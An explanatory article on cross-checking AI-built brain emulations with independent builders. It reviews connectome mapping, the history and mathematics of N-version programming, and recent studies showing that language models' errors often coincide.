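# Independent reconstruction and cross-checking of AI-built brain emulations

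## What an AI-built brain emulation is and what a second one could show

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of one particular brain, at some chosen level of detail, so that it behaves as the brain would and for the same reasons. The usual plan starts with a dead, chemically preserved brain. Technicians image it in very thin layers with an electron microscope, software uses the images to work out which neurons connect to which, and another program runs the resulting network. Researchers have completed the mapping step for whole fruit fly brains, but nobody has emulated a human brain.

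If human brain emulations are ever built, AI systems may well do most of the work, since software already does most of the tracing of neurons in fly brains. Here, "builder" means such a system together with its training data and tools. A builder might work at a scale, or by methods, that no person could follow. One remedy is to give the same job to several builders working independently, compare their results, and investigate any differences. What a second emulation could show depends on which parts of the work it repeats.

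### Emulation and simulation

The distinction in current use comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, and an emulation also reproduces the internal causal dynamics behind them. Their formal version gives the brain a state x(t) that changes by a rule f under inputs I, and outputs O that depend on the state by a rule g:

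x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with state X, update rule F and output rule G simulates the brain if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F equals the brain's update rule f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the model's states.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can copy the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

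*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the website that accompanies the report, requires a "minimal brain emulation" to cover approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses (the contacts through which neurons signal), include diverse cell types, represent each neuron as at least a single electrical unit, and run on the timescale of spikes (the brief pulses that neurons fire). The emulation does not have to learn. Meeting these requirements does not make it accurate, because the report treats faithfulness as a separate quantity, to be measured against the biological brain. The definition of "whole brain" is also unsettled, since the report asks for 90% of the neurons and the website asks for 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume.

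Two correct emulations of one brain may behave differently. Brains contain noise and very plausibly chaos, in which tiny differences grow, so Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise. Anyone who compares two running emulations therefore has to allow for some divergence that isn't caused by error.

### From a preserved brain to a running model

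Four sets of electron microscope images supply most of the evidence on how well the early steps work.

FAFB is a set of electron microscope images of the complete brain of one adult female fruit fly, which Zheng, Lauritzen and colleagues cut into 7,062 sections (*A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster*, 2018). The FlyWire Consortium used these images to make a connectome, a map of neurons and the synaptic connections between them. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports that this connectome has about 130,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

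The hemibrain is a large part of the central brain of a different female fly. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (Scheffer, Xu and colleagues, 2020) maps around 25,000 neurons and 20 million synapses in it.

The male fly central nervous system dataset covers one male's brain and ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord. It contains 166,691 neurons, according to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025).

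MICrONS is a dataset covering a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues recorded the activity of roughly 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched films, then sliced and imaged the same tissue (*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, 2025).

The first step is to preserve the brain. Zheng and colleagues soaked one in heavy metals, which make cell membranes visible under the microscope, and set it in resin to form a hard block.

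Scanning turns the block into images. Zheng and colleagues cut the tissue with a diamond knife into sections about 40 nanometres thick and took about 21 million images. Berg and colleagues used ion beams to shave the face of the tissue between images. Seven of their microscopes ran over 13 months and produced 160 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each 8 nanometres on a side.

Alignment combines the separate pictures into one continuous volume. Software stitches the pictures of each section into a mosaic, then lines up the mosaics through the depth of the brain. About 3% of the FAFB pictures are missing from the volume because their data were lost during sample preparation or imaging.

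Segmentation assigns every voxel in the aligned volume to a neuron or some other cell. The male fly map used a flood-filling network, a neural network that starts from a single point and spreads to all the voxels it classifies as part of the same object. It can stop too early and leave one neuron in pieces (a split error), or leak across a membrane and join two neurons (a merge error). People or software then correct these errors in a slow step called proofreading. Berg and colleagues estimate 44 person-years of proofreading for the male fly, and the hemibrain took more than 50.

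Synapse detection starts from the same images and yields a list of contacts, each with a sending and a receiving side. Combining this list with the segmentation gives the connectome, in which the weight of a connection is usually its number of synapses. The detector for the male fly reached a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.81, so nearly a fifth of the synapses it marked were false and it missed nearly a fifth of the real ones. Many true contacts also end on a twig that nobody has attached to a neuron. Only 40.1% of the connections in the male fly have a proofread neuron at both ends. The connectome that Berg and colleagues call finished is therefore much more complete in its neurons than in its synapses.

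The next step is to infer from the wiring map the cell parameters that a simulation needs: how strong each synapse is, whether it excites or inhibits, and how readily each neuron fires. Electron microscope images contain little of this information. Scheffer and colleagues use the synapse count as "strength" but concede that they have no measure of the true coupling. Their images could not show gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons), and the team did not separate glia (non-neuronal brain cells) into individual cells. Recordings from the living animal can supply some of the missing numbers, which is why MICrONS is valuable. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that many parameters remain unconstrained without such recordings.

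The last step is simulation, which computes activity over time from the connectome, the parameters and sensory input. Simulations often use leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up their inputs, gradually lose the accumulated charge, and fire when the total crosses a threshold. Researchers can test the output against recordings not used for fitting, or connect the model to a virtual body and observe the body's behavior.

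### The state of the field in late 2026

Mapping is well ahead of modelling. The male fly connectome appeared in *Cell* in September 2026. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) of Google Research call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons and report 125 million synaptic connections. The preprint by Berg and colleagues reports 312 million detected receiving sites. The smaller figure is 40.1% of the larger, so it presumably counts only connections with both ends on proofread neurons. Januszewski and Jain also mention a recently released map of a complete female brain and nerve cord.

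Among vertebrates, the larval zebrafish is closest. Google and Harvard are preparing a whole-brain dataset that includes structure and molecular cell type, and a preliminary release, Fish Fire&Wire, combines brain-wide activity and wiring from the same fish. Proofreading of the zebrafish brain is not finished. The 2025 report describes mouse projects aiming to cover 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain. The largest human sample at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, roughly a millionth of the whole brain. Reviewers had fully proofread 104 of its some 16,000 neurons.

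Claims about running emulations need more care. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, reported 91% "behavior accuracy" for a model that uses the FlyWire wiring, synapse counts as weights, a map of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and integrate-and-fire dynamics. Two days later Eon Systems gave a longer and more modest account in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explaining that the project joins an existing brain model by Shiu and colleagues to an existing virtual body. A handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons (cells that carry commands from the brain to the body) steer controllers that had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The model also seems to fall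 short of the 2025 report's minimum for cell types, since Andregg distinguishes neurons only by whether they are excitatory or inhibitory.

A control experiment appeared two weeks after the announcement. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a model of a nematode worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and successfully trained it to walk with deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A virtual body that moves like a fly is therefore weak evidence that a fly's brain is in control. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded to The Transmitter that the company's model is not a full copy of a fly. Eon still plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

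Academic forecasts are longer. The Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that scientists expect full fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years and a human one in a few decades. It was presenting the 2025 report, of which one of its own investigators is an author, so this is hardly a second opinion. (Shiu is another of the report's authors and holds equity in Eon.)

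### Why people might fail to check a builder, and why comparison might still work

The most obvious obstacle is scale. If the human brain's 86 billion neurons each needed as much human proofreading as the male fly's did, the work would take about 23 million person-years, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

Quantity would matter less if people knew what a correct result looked like. Sandberg and Bostrom's case that emulation is feasible rests on the hypothesis that a complete list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change would be enough, without anyone understanding the brain as a whole. That helps builders, but it leaves inspectors without a theory of the whole brain to check the emulation against.

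A capable builder might also read things in the data that people cannot see, as already happens in a small way. Scheffer and colleagues found no obvious visual cue in their fly images to whether a synapse excites or inhibits. Neural networks now predict the transmitter chemical from such images, and Eon's fly emulation uses those predictions to set whether its synapses excite or inhibit. A person cannot confirm the predictions by looking at the same images. A superhuman builder might fill in most of an emulation's parameters this way.

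Comparison avoids some of this because it requires no insight into how either builder worked. Two reconstructions of one scan refer to the same voxels, so a simple program can list every place where one builder joined two fragments and the other kept them apart. People or other tools can then check each of those places in the images. Comparison works best early in the process. By the parameter stage, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, recordings of ordinary activity often don't determine a single set of values, so two builders can choose different values that fit the evidence equally well. At every stage, the method depends on the builders making different mistakes.

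### What a duplicate can reveal

A project can repeat any of five things, alone or together. Fly and mouse researchers have some experience repeating the first three, but for human emulations everything in the table is inferred.

| What is duplicated | What the two versions still share | Errors a comparison can reveal | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specimen: a second brain | Methods of imaging and reconstruction | Damage peculiar to one brain; cell types drawn wrongly from one animal | Whatever the methods miss in every brain; real individual differences can pass for errors |
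| Scan: the same tissue, imaged again | The preserved tissue | Blurred or missing pictures, debris, bad stitching | Damage from fixing, staining or cutting |
| Reconstruction: a second builder, same images | The images, and perhaps the training data | Split and merge errors, missed or invented synapses, wrong signs | Anything the images do not show; mistakes both builders learned |
| Simulator: the same model on other software or hardware | Wiring, parameters and equations | Programming bugs, rounding errors | Wrong wiring or wrong equations |
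| Judge: a second party that compares and scores | The emulations under test | Mismatched neurons, a biased or careless score | Faults that neither judge tests for |

A second specimen has proved useful in flies, where comparison with the male led Berg and colleagues to revise the cell types of about 4% of FlyWire's neurons. A second specimen would help less with an emulation of a particular person, who has only one brain. Another person's brain could be used to test the method, but not to settle whether a given synapse in the first brain was real.

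These comparisons all directly measure reliability, the degree to which repeated attempts give the same result, rather than validity, which is whether the result matches the brain. If builders disagree on a matter of fact, such as whether a particular axon touches a particular dendrite, at least one of them is wrong, but builders who agree may have made the same mistake. For example, any number of excellent builders could reconstruct the same connectome from the hemibrain images without a single gap junction in it, and their agreement would not show how many gap junctions the fly had.

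Behaviour can mislead in the same way. Suppose two companies each built a walking virtual fly and found that the gaits matched closely. Given Brunton's experiment, the match might reflect only the body and training that the two flies had in common. Evidence of validity has to come from the brain itself by a route the builders did not share, such as the recordings that Bae and colleagues made in the living mouse before anyone cut the tissue.

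## Why separately written programs fail together

Nobody has tested whether separate builders of brain emulations would make different mistakes. But software engineers tested this with ordinary programs forty years ago and found that programmers working separately often make the same mistakes. Their mathematics also applies to brain emulations if a "version" is one builder's output and an "input" is one location in a scan.

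### N-version programming

In the late 1970s Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his colleagues proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions then run on the same inputs, and a small program called a voter compares their outputs and passes on the majority answer. Hardware engineers already ran three copies of a component and took a majority vote, because parts wear out at different times. Copies of a program all contain the same bugs, so software needs versions that differ.

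The attraction is easy to calculate. Suppose each of three versions fails on a fraction p of inputs, and the failures are independent, so that knowing one version has failed gives no information about the others. The vote goes wrong if at least two versions fail. Exactly two fail with probability 3p²(1 − p), since there are three ways to pick the pair, and all three fail with probability p³. Together:

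3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, a majority vote fails on about three inputs in a million, over 300 times less often than a single program. By this reasoning, mediocre programs would be good enough if there were enough of them. Someone suggested buying them by mail order from hobbyists.

### The experiment of 1986

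John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California at Irvine thought the independence assumption might be false, because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in a journal in January 1986, describes how they tested it. They had 27 students, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile by checking 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius.

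The students were told not to discuss the work, but they could consult any reference book. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for each program, so that a common test set would not filter out common bugs. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the 241 results per input with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests. Any mismatch counted as a failure.

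Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, including 343 on which three failed and two on which eight failed. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 inputs with shared failures, according to a calculation in the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming*. The observed count was 100 standard deviations above the expected one, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

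Programmers working at different universities still produced programs with the same faults. Every common fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved versions from both universities, and one Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together on 325 inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

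Programs that share a fault do not always fail together, though. The cosine mistake caused simultaneous failures on only eight inputs, because the programs that contained it mostly failed in different borderline cases. Conversely, programs with seemingly unrelated faults sometimes failed on the same input.

### The critics

Avizienis had described the method's "fundamental conjecture" as the idea that independent programming efforts would make similar errors improbable. He and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

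The critics blamed the results on casual programming by students. Knight and Leveson reply that their critics used students too, and that their own programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in one of Kelly's experiments (though they concede that his tests may have been unusually hard). Joseph objected to counting cases where two versions gave different wrong answers as failures of the vote. Knight and Leveson respond that a system with no majority still fails to deliver an answer, and that voting on each output separately, as the critics wanted, gave identical results.

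Avizienis also thought the task was too small to allow much diversity. Its specification was 6 pages long and one program had only 327 lines, whereas a flight-control experiment at UCLA had a 64-page specification and programs of at least 1,250 lines. Both tasks were tiny by industrial standards. Knight and Leveson add that the UCLA specification was longer partly because it prescribed the algorithms, which leaves programmers less room to differ.

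The UCLA team, whose experiment was claimed to have found almost no shared faults, counted identical faults and did not test whether the programs' failures coincided. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities did test this, and again rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

The critics had a better case on testing. Two hundred random inputs is a light test for safety software, even though the students had also tested their own programs. Lyu later took part in a stricter experiment with 34 student teams in Hong Kong, which Cai, Lyu and Vouk report in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. After an acceptance test of about 1,200 cases, only four of the 34 versions failed on any of 100,000 random inputs. Two pairs of versions failed together, on 25 and 32 inputs. If the four versions had failed independently,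 we would expect about 63 joint failures in total from their failure rates, so the observed 57 is no excess. Four faulty programs are too few to prove much, but the result is roughly what the defenders had predicted for well-tested versions.

Before that test, however, some of the Hong Kong teams' programs shared bugs. Thirteen of the 34 teams made the same mistake with a display setting. Four forgot to trim the sensor readings to 12 bits, a mistake that 11 of the 20 American teams had made on the same problem 17 years earlier. Testing removed these shared mistakes because somebody already knew the right answers, but nobody would know them for most of a human brain.

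*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) explains how independent errors in separately written programs can cause failures at the same time. The missile program combines many conditions with OR operations, which return "true" if any input is true. A wrong input therefore affects the result only when all the other inputs are false, and this happens at the same time in every version. Bishop calculated that this effect could make failures coincide ten or a hundred times more often than expected by chance, which is enough to account for the tenfold excess reported in 1986. So the excess may overstate how similarly the programmers thought.

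However, the reason failures coincide does not affect the outcome of a vote. Bishop notes that the NASA programs had little room for this masking, and that having three of them vote still reduced the failure rate only by a factor of about four compared with a single program.

### Hard inputs and easy inputs

Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) explains why separately written programs do not fail independently, even when their programmers never communicate. It considers a large population of programmers who could have written the program. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the fraction of that population whose program would fail on x.

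Draw two programmers at random. On a given input x their programs fail independently, each with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Now let the input vary too. A single version fails with probability p, the average of θ over all inputs, and two versions fail together with the average of θ². By the definition of variance (the average of θ² minus the square of the average of θ), that gives:

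P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be p² alone. The extra term is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications. Programmers who work separately can still write programs that fail together, because they are solving the same problem and some of its inputs are harder than others.

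The cost can be large. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which versions fail on average two times in 10,000 and no input defeats more than 10% of programmers. To push the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take 17 versions, where the independence formula predicts five. (One in a billion per hour is the usual reading of the limit on catastrophic failures in civil aircraft, according to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*.)

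As an example with invented numbers, suppose a builder has to decide at each of many locations in a brain scan whether two fragments belong to the same neuron. At 99% of locations the images are clear and the chance of a mistake is 0.001. At the remaining 1% the membrane is blurred and the chance of a mistake is 0.5, no better than a coin toss.

| Kind of location | Share of locations | One version fails | A vote of three fails |
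|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 0.1% | 0.0003% |
| Blurred | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| All | 100% | 0.60% | 0.50% |

Someone who knew only the overall error rate of 0.60% and assumed independence would calculate from 3p² − 2p³ that the vote fails at 0.011% of locations. The true figure is over 45 times higher. Voting nearly eliminates mistakes at clear locations, but almost all of the risk is at blurred ones, where each program is as likely to be wrong as right and adding more programs to the vote doesn't help.

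On inputs where difficulty exceeds 0.5, meaning that more than half the population of versions fails, adding versions makes the majority vote worse. Eckhardt and Lee prove that if there are no such inputs, a majority vote is on average at least as good as a single version.

### Using different methods on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all versions come from one population, which works in one way and finds the same inputs hard. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller dropped that assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Let method A have difficulty θ_A(x) and method B have difficulty θ_B(x). A version made by each method then gives:

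P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, zero if their difficulties are unrelated, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Variance can't be negative, so versions from a single population will, on average, fail together at least as often as independent versions would, while versions from different methods can fail together less often than that.

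Suppose a second builder in the example also finds 1% of locations hard, but a different 1%. Two builders of the same kind both fail at 0.25% of locations. A mixed pair both fail at only 0.001%, which is below the 0.004% that independence predicts. The average of (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative, so a mixed pair's rate of joint failure is never higher than the average of the rates for an A pair and a B pair. A mixed pair can still fail together more often than two versions made by the better method, if the other method is poor enough.

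Negative dependence has turned up in practice. In a reactor-protection experiment, Bishop found pairs of faults that never made both programs fail together, because one program's fault could only produce a false "1" and the other's only a false "0". Similarly, if one builder only ever split neurons wrongly and another only ever merged them wrongly, they could never both be wrong about the same join, so comparing their reconstructions would expose every mistake.

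Superficial differences between programs are much less useful. Bishop reports that the choice of programming language had little bearing on shared faults. The programs have to differ in which inputs are hard for them, and for brain reconstruction that may require different evidence as well as different software.

### How many versions a set is worth

A convenient summary of all this is the effective number of versions, the number of fully independent versions that would give the same protection as a correlated set:

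N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two versions. The formula comes from the variance of the share of versions that fail on a random input. For N independent versions, that variance is p(1 − p)/N. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)ρ. The formula gives the number of independent versions that would have the same variance. Ten versions are equivalent to ten independent ones if ρ is 0, and to one if ρ is 1.

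In Eckhardt and Lee's model, ρ equals Var(θ) divided by p(1 − p). In the fragment example ρ is 0.41, so three versions are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 2.1. Adding more versions can never raise this above 1/ρ, or 2.4.

The effective number is a rough guide. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how versions fail together, and a variant of the example supports their doubt. In the variant, 1.43% of locations have a failure chance of 0.418 and the rest never cause a mistake. This leaves p, ρ and therefore the effective number unchanged. Yet a vote of 101 versions would fail at about 0.07% of locations, against 0.50% in the original example, because the failure chance at the hard locations is now below one half. "Same protection" strictly refers to the variance, and the failure rate of a vote also depends on how the difficulty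 is spread.

### The revival with AI-written programs

N-version programming stayed niche, largely because each version cost as much as a whole program. AI systems have removed most of that cost, and in 2026 researchers returned to the old experiments.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200-case screen, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million inputs. At least two of the other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points, when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. Programs from different tools and in different languages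 often failed on the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues nevertheless consider the method useful, since the average number of failures fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for votes of three. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for over half of the single-version total, and any vote with two better programs suppresses most of its errors. The failures that remain after voting are almost exactly what we would expect if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A random trio would contain at least two of those 18 programs 31% of the time, which gives an average of 131 failures. On those inputs, a single program would fail about 38% of the time and a vote of three 31%. Voting removed the mistakes unique to one program but barely reduced the shared ones, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict.

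Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a broader test. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, they had twelve language models write solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain expected if the versions had failed independently, and the figure fell below 30% when one model wrote all five. Mixing models helped, but their failures still coincided far more often than they would by chance.

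### When correct versions disagree

Separately written programs can also disagree when neither contains a mistake, which is known as the consistent comparison problem. Computers round numbers, so two correct ways of calculating a quantity can give results that differ in the last digit. This difference usually goes unnoticed, but if each program then checks whether the quantity exceeds a threshold, one may answer "yes" and the other "no".

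An earlier trial of the missile problem had run into this, so Knight and Leveson gave every programmer the same function for comparing numbers at limited precision. The problem persisted in a milder form. Forty years later, Ron and colleagues found that some programs tested an angle's complement instead of the angle itself. The two tests are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but in borderline cases the shared function gave different answers.

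Rounding more coarsely does not solve the problem, because nearly equal numbers can still round to different values. For example, 0.49 rounds to 0 and 0.51 rounds to 1. Any rule that turns a continuous quantity into a decision has a threshold, and nearly equal numbers can fall on opposite sides of it.

Builders of brain emulations would constantly disagree over values close to a threshold. If two builders join fragments whenever a matching score exceeds 0.5, and they score the same pair at 0.4999 and 0.5001, only the second will join it. One of them must be wrong about the tissue, but the disagreement comes from unclear images, not a defect in either builder. The same thing can happen in a running emulation when a neuron is close to its firing threshold, and one extra spike can change what happens downstream.

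Builders can therefore help by reporting their scores along with their decisions, so that whoever compares the reconstructions can tell a near tie from a clear contradiction. Software engineers did something similar by making versions compare intermediate results within a tolerance. This required every version to calculate the same intermediate quantities in the same order, which made the versions more alike. Two reconstructions of one scan largely avoid this problem because they already refer to the same voxels.

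### Voting and comparison

A voter keeps a system running by using the majority output, so disagreements go unnoticed unless someone logs them. Some safety systems instead run two versions and only compare their outputs. Knight and Leveson report that two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and left the job to backup procedures. Swedish railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when two programs disagreed.

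A compared pair is dangerous only when both versions fail. If each version fails independently with probability p, this happens with probability p². A majority vote of three fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is nearly three times as high when p is small. The pair is safer but stops more often. Stopping is a problem for an aircraft in flight, but it matters little to a project that is still assembling a wiring map and can look at the images again.

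In the fragment example, where each decision is a yes or a no, three builders would disagree at 1.05% of locations, and somebody would have to investigate each one. A majority vote would settle these disagreements at once, but the result would be wrong at 0.50% of all locations. In three quarters of those errors (0.375% of locations), one builder was right but outvoted, so a comparison would have flagged them. In the remaining quarter (0.125%), all three builders made the same error, which neither voting nor comparison would detect.

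Some advocates of paired programs proposed to skip checking wherever two versions agreed, because they thought identical faults were unlikely. Knight and Leveson note that two earlier experiments had done this and so could not have detected any errors the versions had in common. Builders of human brain emulations would be tempted to take the same shortcut, because they would agree on far more locations than they disagreed on.

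Investigating the flagged locations also takes better evidence than the builders had. Most of those in the example are blurred spots where a fourth builder working from the same images would have to guess too.

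## How alike the mistakes of AI builders are, and what independence requires

Using several AI builders would give less protection the more often they fail at the same places in a scan. The closest thing to a measurement of this comes from language models answering questions with known answers. Their errors often coincide, even when the models come from rival developers.

### Shared errors on questions with known answers

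*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' responses in three datasets. For a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. For Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 such questions. In the third dataset, 20 models rated how well 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions matched. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% of the time on Hugging Face. If models picked at random among the wrong options, those figures would be 33% and 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options tempt almost anyone.

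Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. In Kim and colleagues' regression on Helm, two average models from different companies gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions both got wrong. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure was about 74%. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy added only about 5 percentage points.

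Faulty answer keys could explain some of this, because when the key is wrong, good models give the correct answer and the scoring counts it as a shared mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a check for this in small models' numerical estimates. An audit flagged possible key errors in 5.5% of the questions, but removing those questions changed the average error per question by only about 5%. The errors of different models correlated at 0.59, so by the formula for the effective number of versions, 30 answers from different models were worth 1.65 independent ones.

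More accurate AI builders can be safer even if their errors become more correlated, because they may share fewer errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two builders each fail at 10% of locations and their failures have a correlation of 0.3. They fail together at 3.7% of locations. If each improves to a 1% failure rate while the correlation rises to 0.6, they fail together at only 0.6% of locations. But the second builder would then repeat 60% of the first one's errors, up from 37%, so comparing them would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

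In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each from a different developer, to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the estimate minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. Removing the 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

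These correlations probably overstate how much the models share mistakes, because every forecaster's error on a question depends on the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared only their ignorance of the outcomes.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, ran a simulated market in which ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on the answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The copies' errors correlated at 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. A market of 40 copies also did no better than one copy. Errors of models from four different families correlated at 0.40, which would make ten such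 forecasters worth about 2.2 independent ones. The questions may exaggerate the effect, since models that learned from similar text have probably picked up the same misconceptions.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, October 2026). The best model answered 90.5% correctly, and a majority vote of all 15 answered 84.3% correctly. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

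The vote was still correct on 75% of the questions, ten percentage points better than the average model. That comparison matters because a project may not know in advance which of its builders is best. But a vote among 15 independent models with the same average accuracy would have been correct on about 98% of the questions. Voting achieved about two-fifths of the gain that independent models would have given, close to the 44% that Nogueira and colleagues measured for AI-written programs.

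Two of the ten hardest legal questions concerned a government resolution that the researchers had not given to the models, and only one of the 30 answers was right. Builders would be in the same position with any part of a brain that the images don't show.

### Whether a different developer is enough

The evidence conflicts on how much a project would gain by using AI builders from different companies. Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer raises the overlap in errors by only 2 to 7 percentage points on the two leaderboards. Manrique and colleagues found that models grouped by ability rather than vendor, with Claude Opus closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet.

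*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI judges, models that choose the better of two answers. The errors of leading judges from different companies correlated at 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. Pairing a leading judge with a weaker one whose weights anyone can download cut the correlation to 0.07.

Such mixtures don't always produce the most accurate vote, because the weaker models add mistakes of their own. A project that investigates disagreements instead of voting could still prefer them because they provide a second opinion that differs from the first, though it would have more false alarms to look into.

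Correlations between pairs can also understate the risk of the worst case, in which every builder fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one test and 6 of 200 in another, about 3% each time. These counts are small, but they are far higher than a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations.

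### From questions to tissue

A language model answers a legal question using what it learned from text, and different developers train on much of the same text. A builder tracing a neuron relies mostly on the images in front of it, so its errors may depend less on the text it was trained on. But the question of whether two fragments belong to the same neuron has only one wrong answer, so two builders that both get it wrong will always agree.

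Tests on images come somewhat closer to the work of building brain emulations. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 image-and-text models from eight families on questions about pictures. Their errors overlapped so much that together they were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5 to 6.5% of the questions, most of the models agreed on a wrong answer even though the best model was right.

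In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 vision-language models on some of the decisions that proofreaders make from electron microscope images, such as whether a marked spot is a synapse or whether two fragments belong together. Without examples, most models did no better than chance, and many gave the same answer every time.

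Li and colleagues then trained three of the models further on corrections by expert proofreaders. These models scored 94 to 95% on split errors and around 90% on merge errors, where guessing would score 50%. A specialised network trained on the same corrections did equally well.

Li and colleagues did not report whether the models failed at the same sites, and we can't tell from their similar scores. Two models that each fail at about 6% of sites will both fail at about 0.4% of sites if their errors are independent, and at about 6% if they fail at the same sites. Someone could count the shared failures, since the test set contains 101,929 sites with expert answers.

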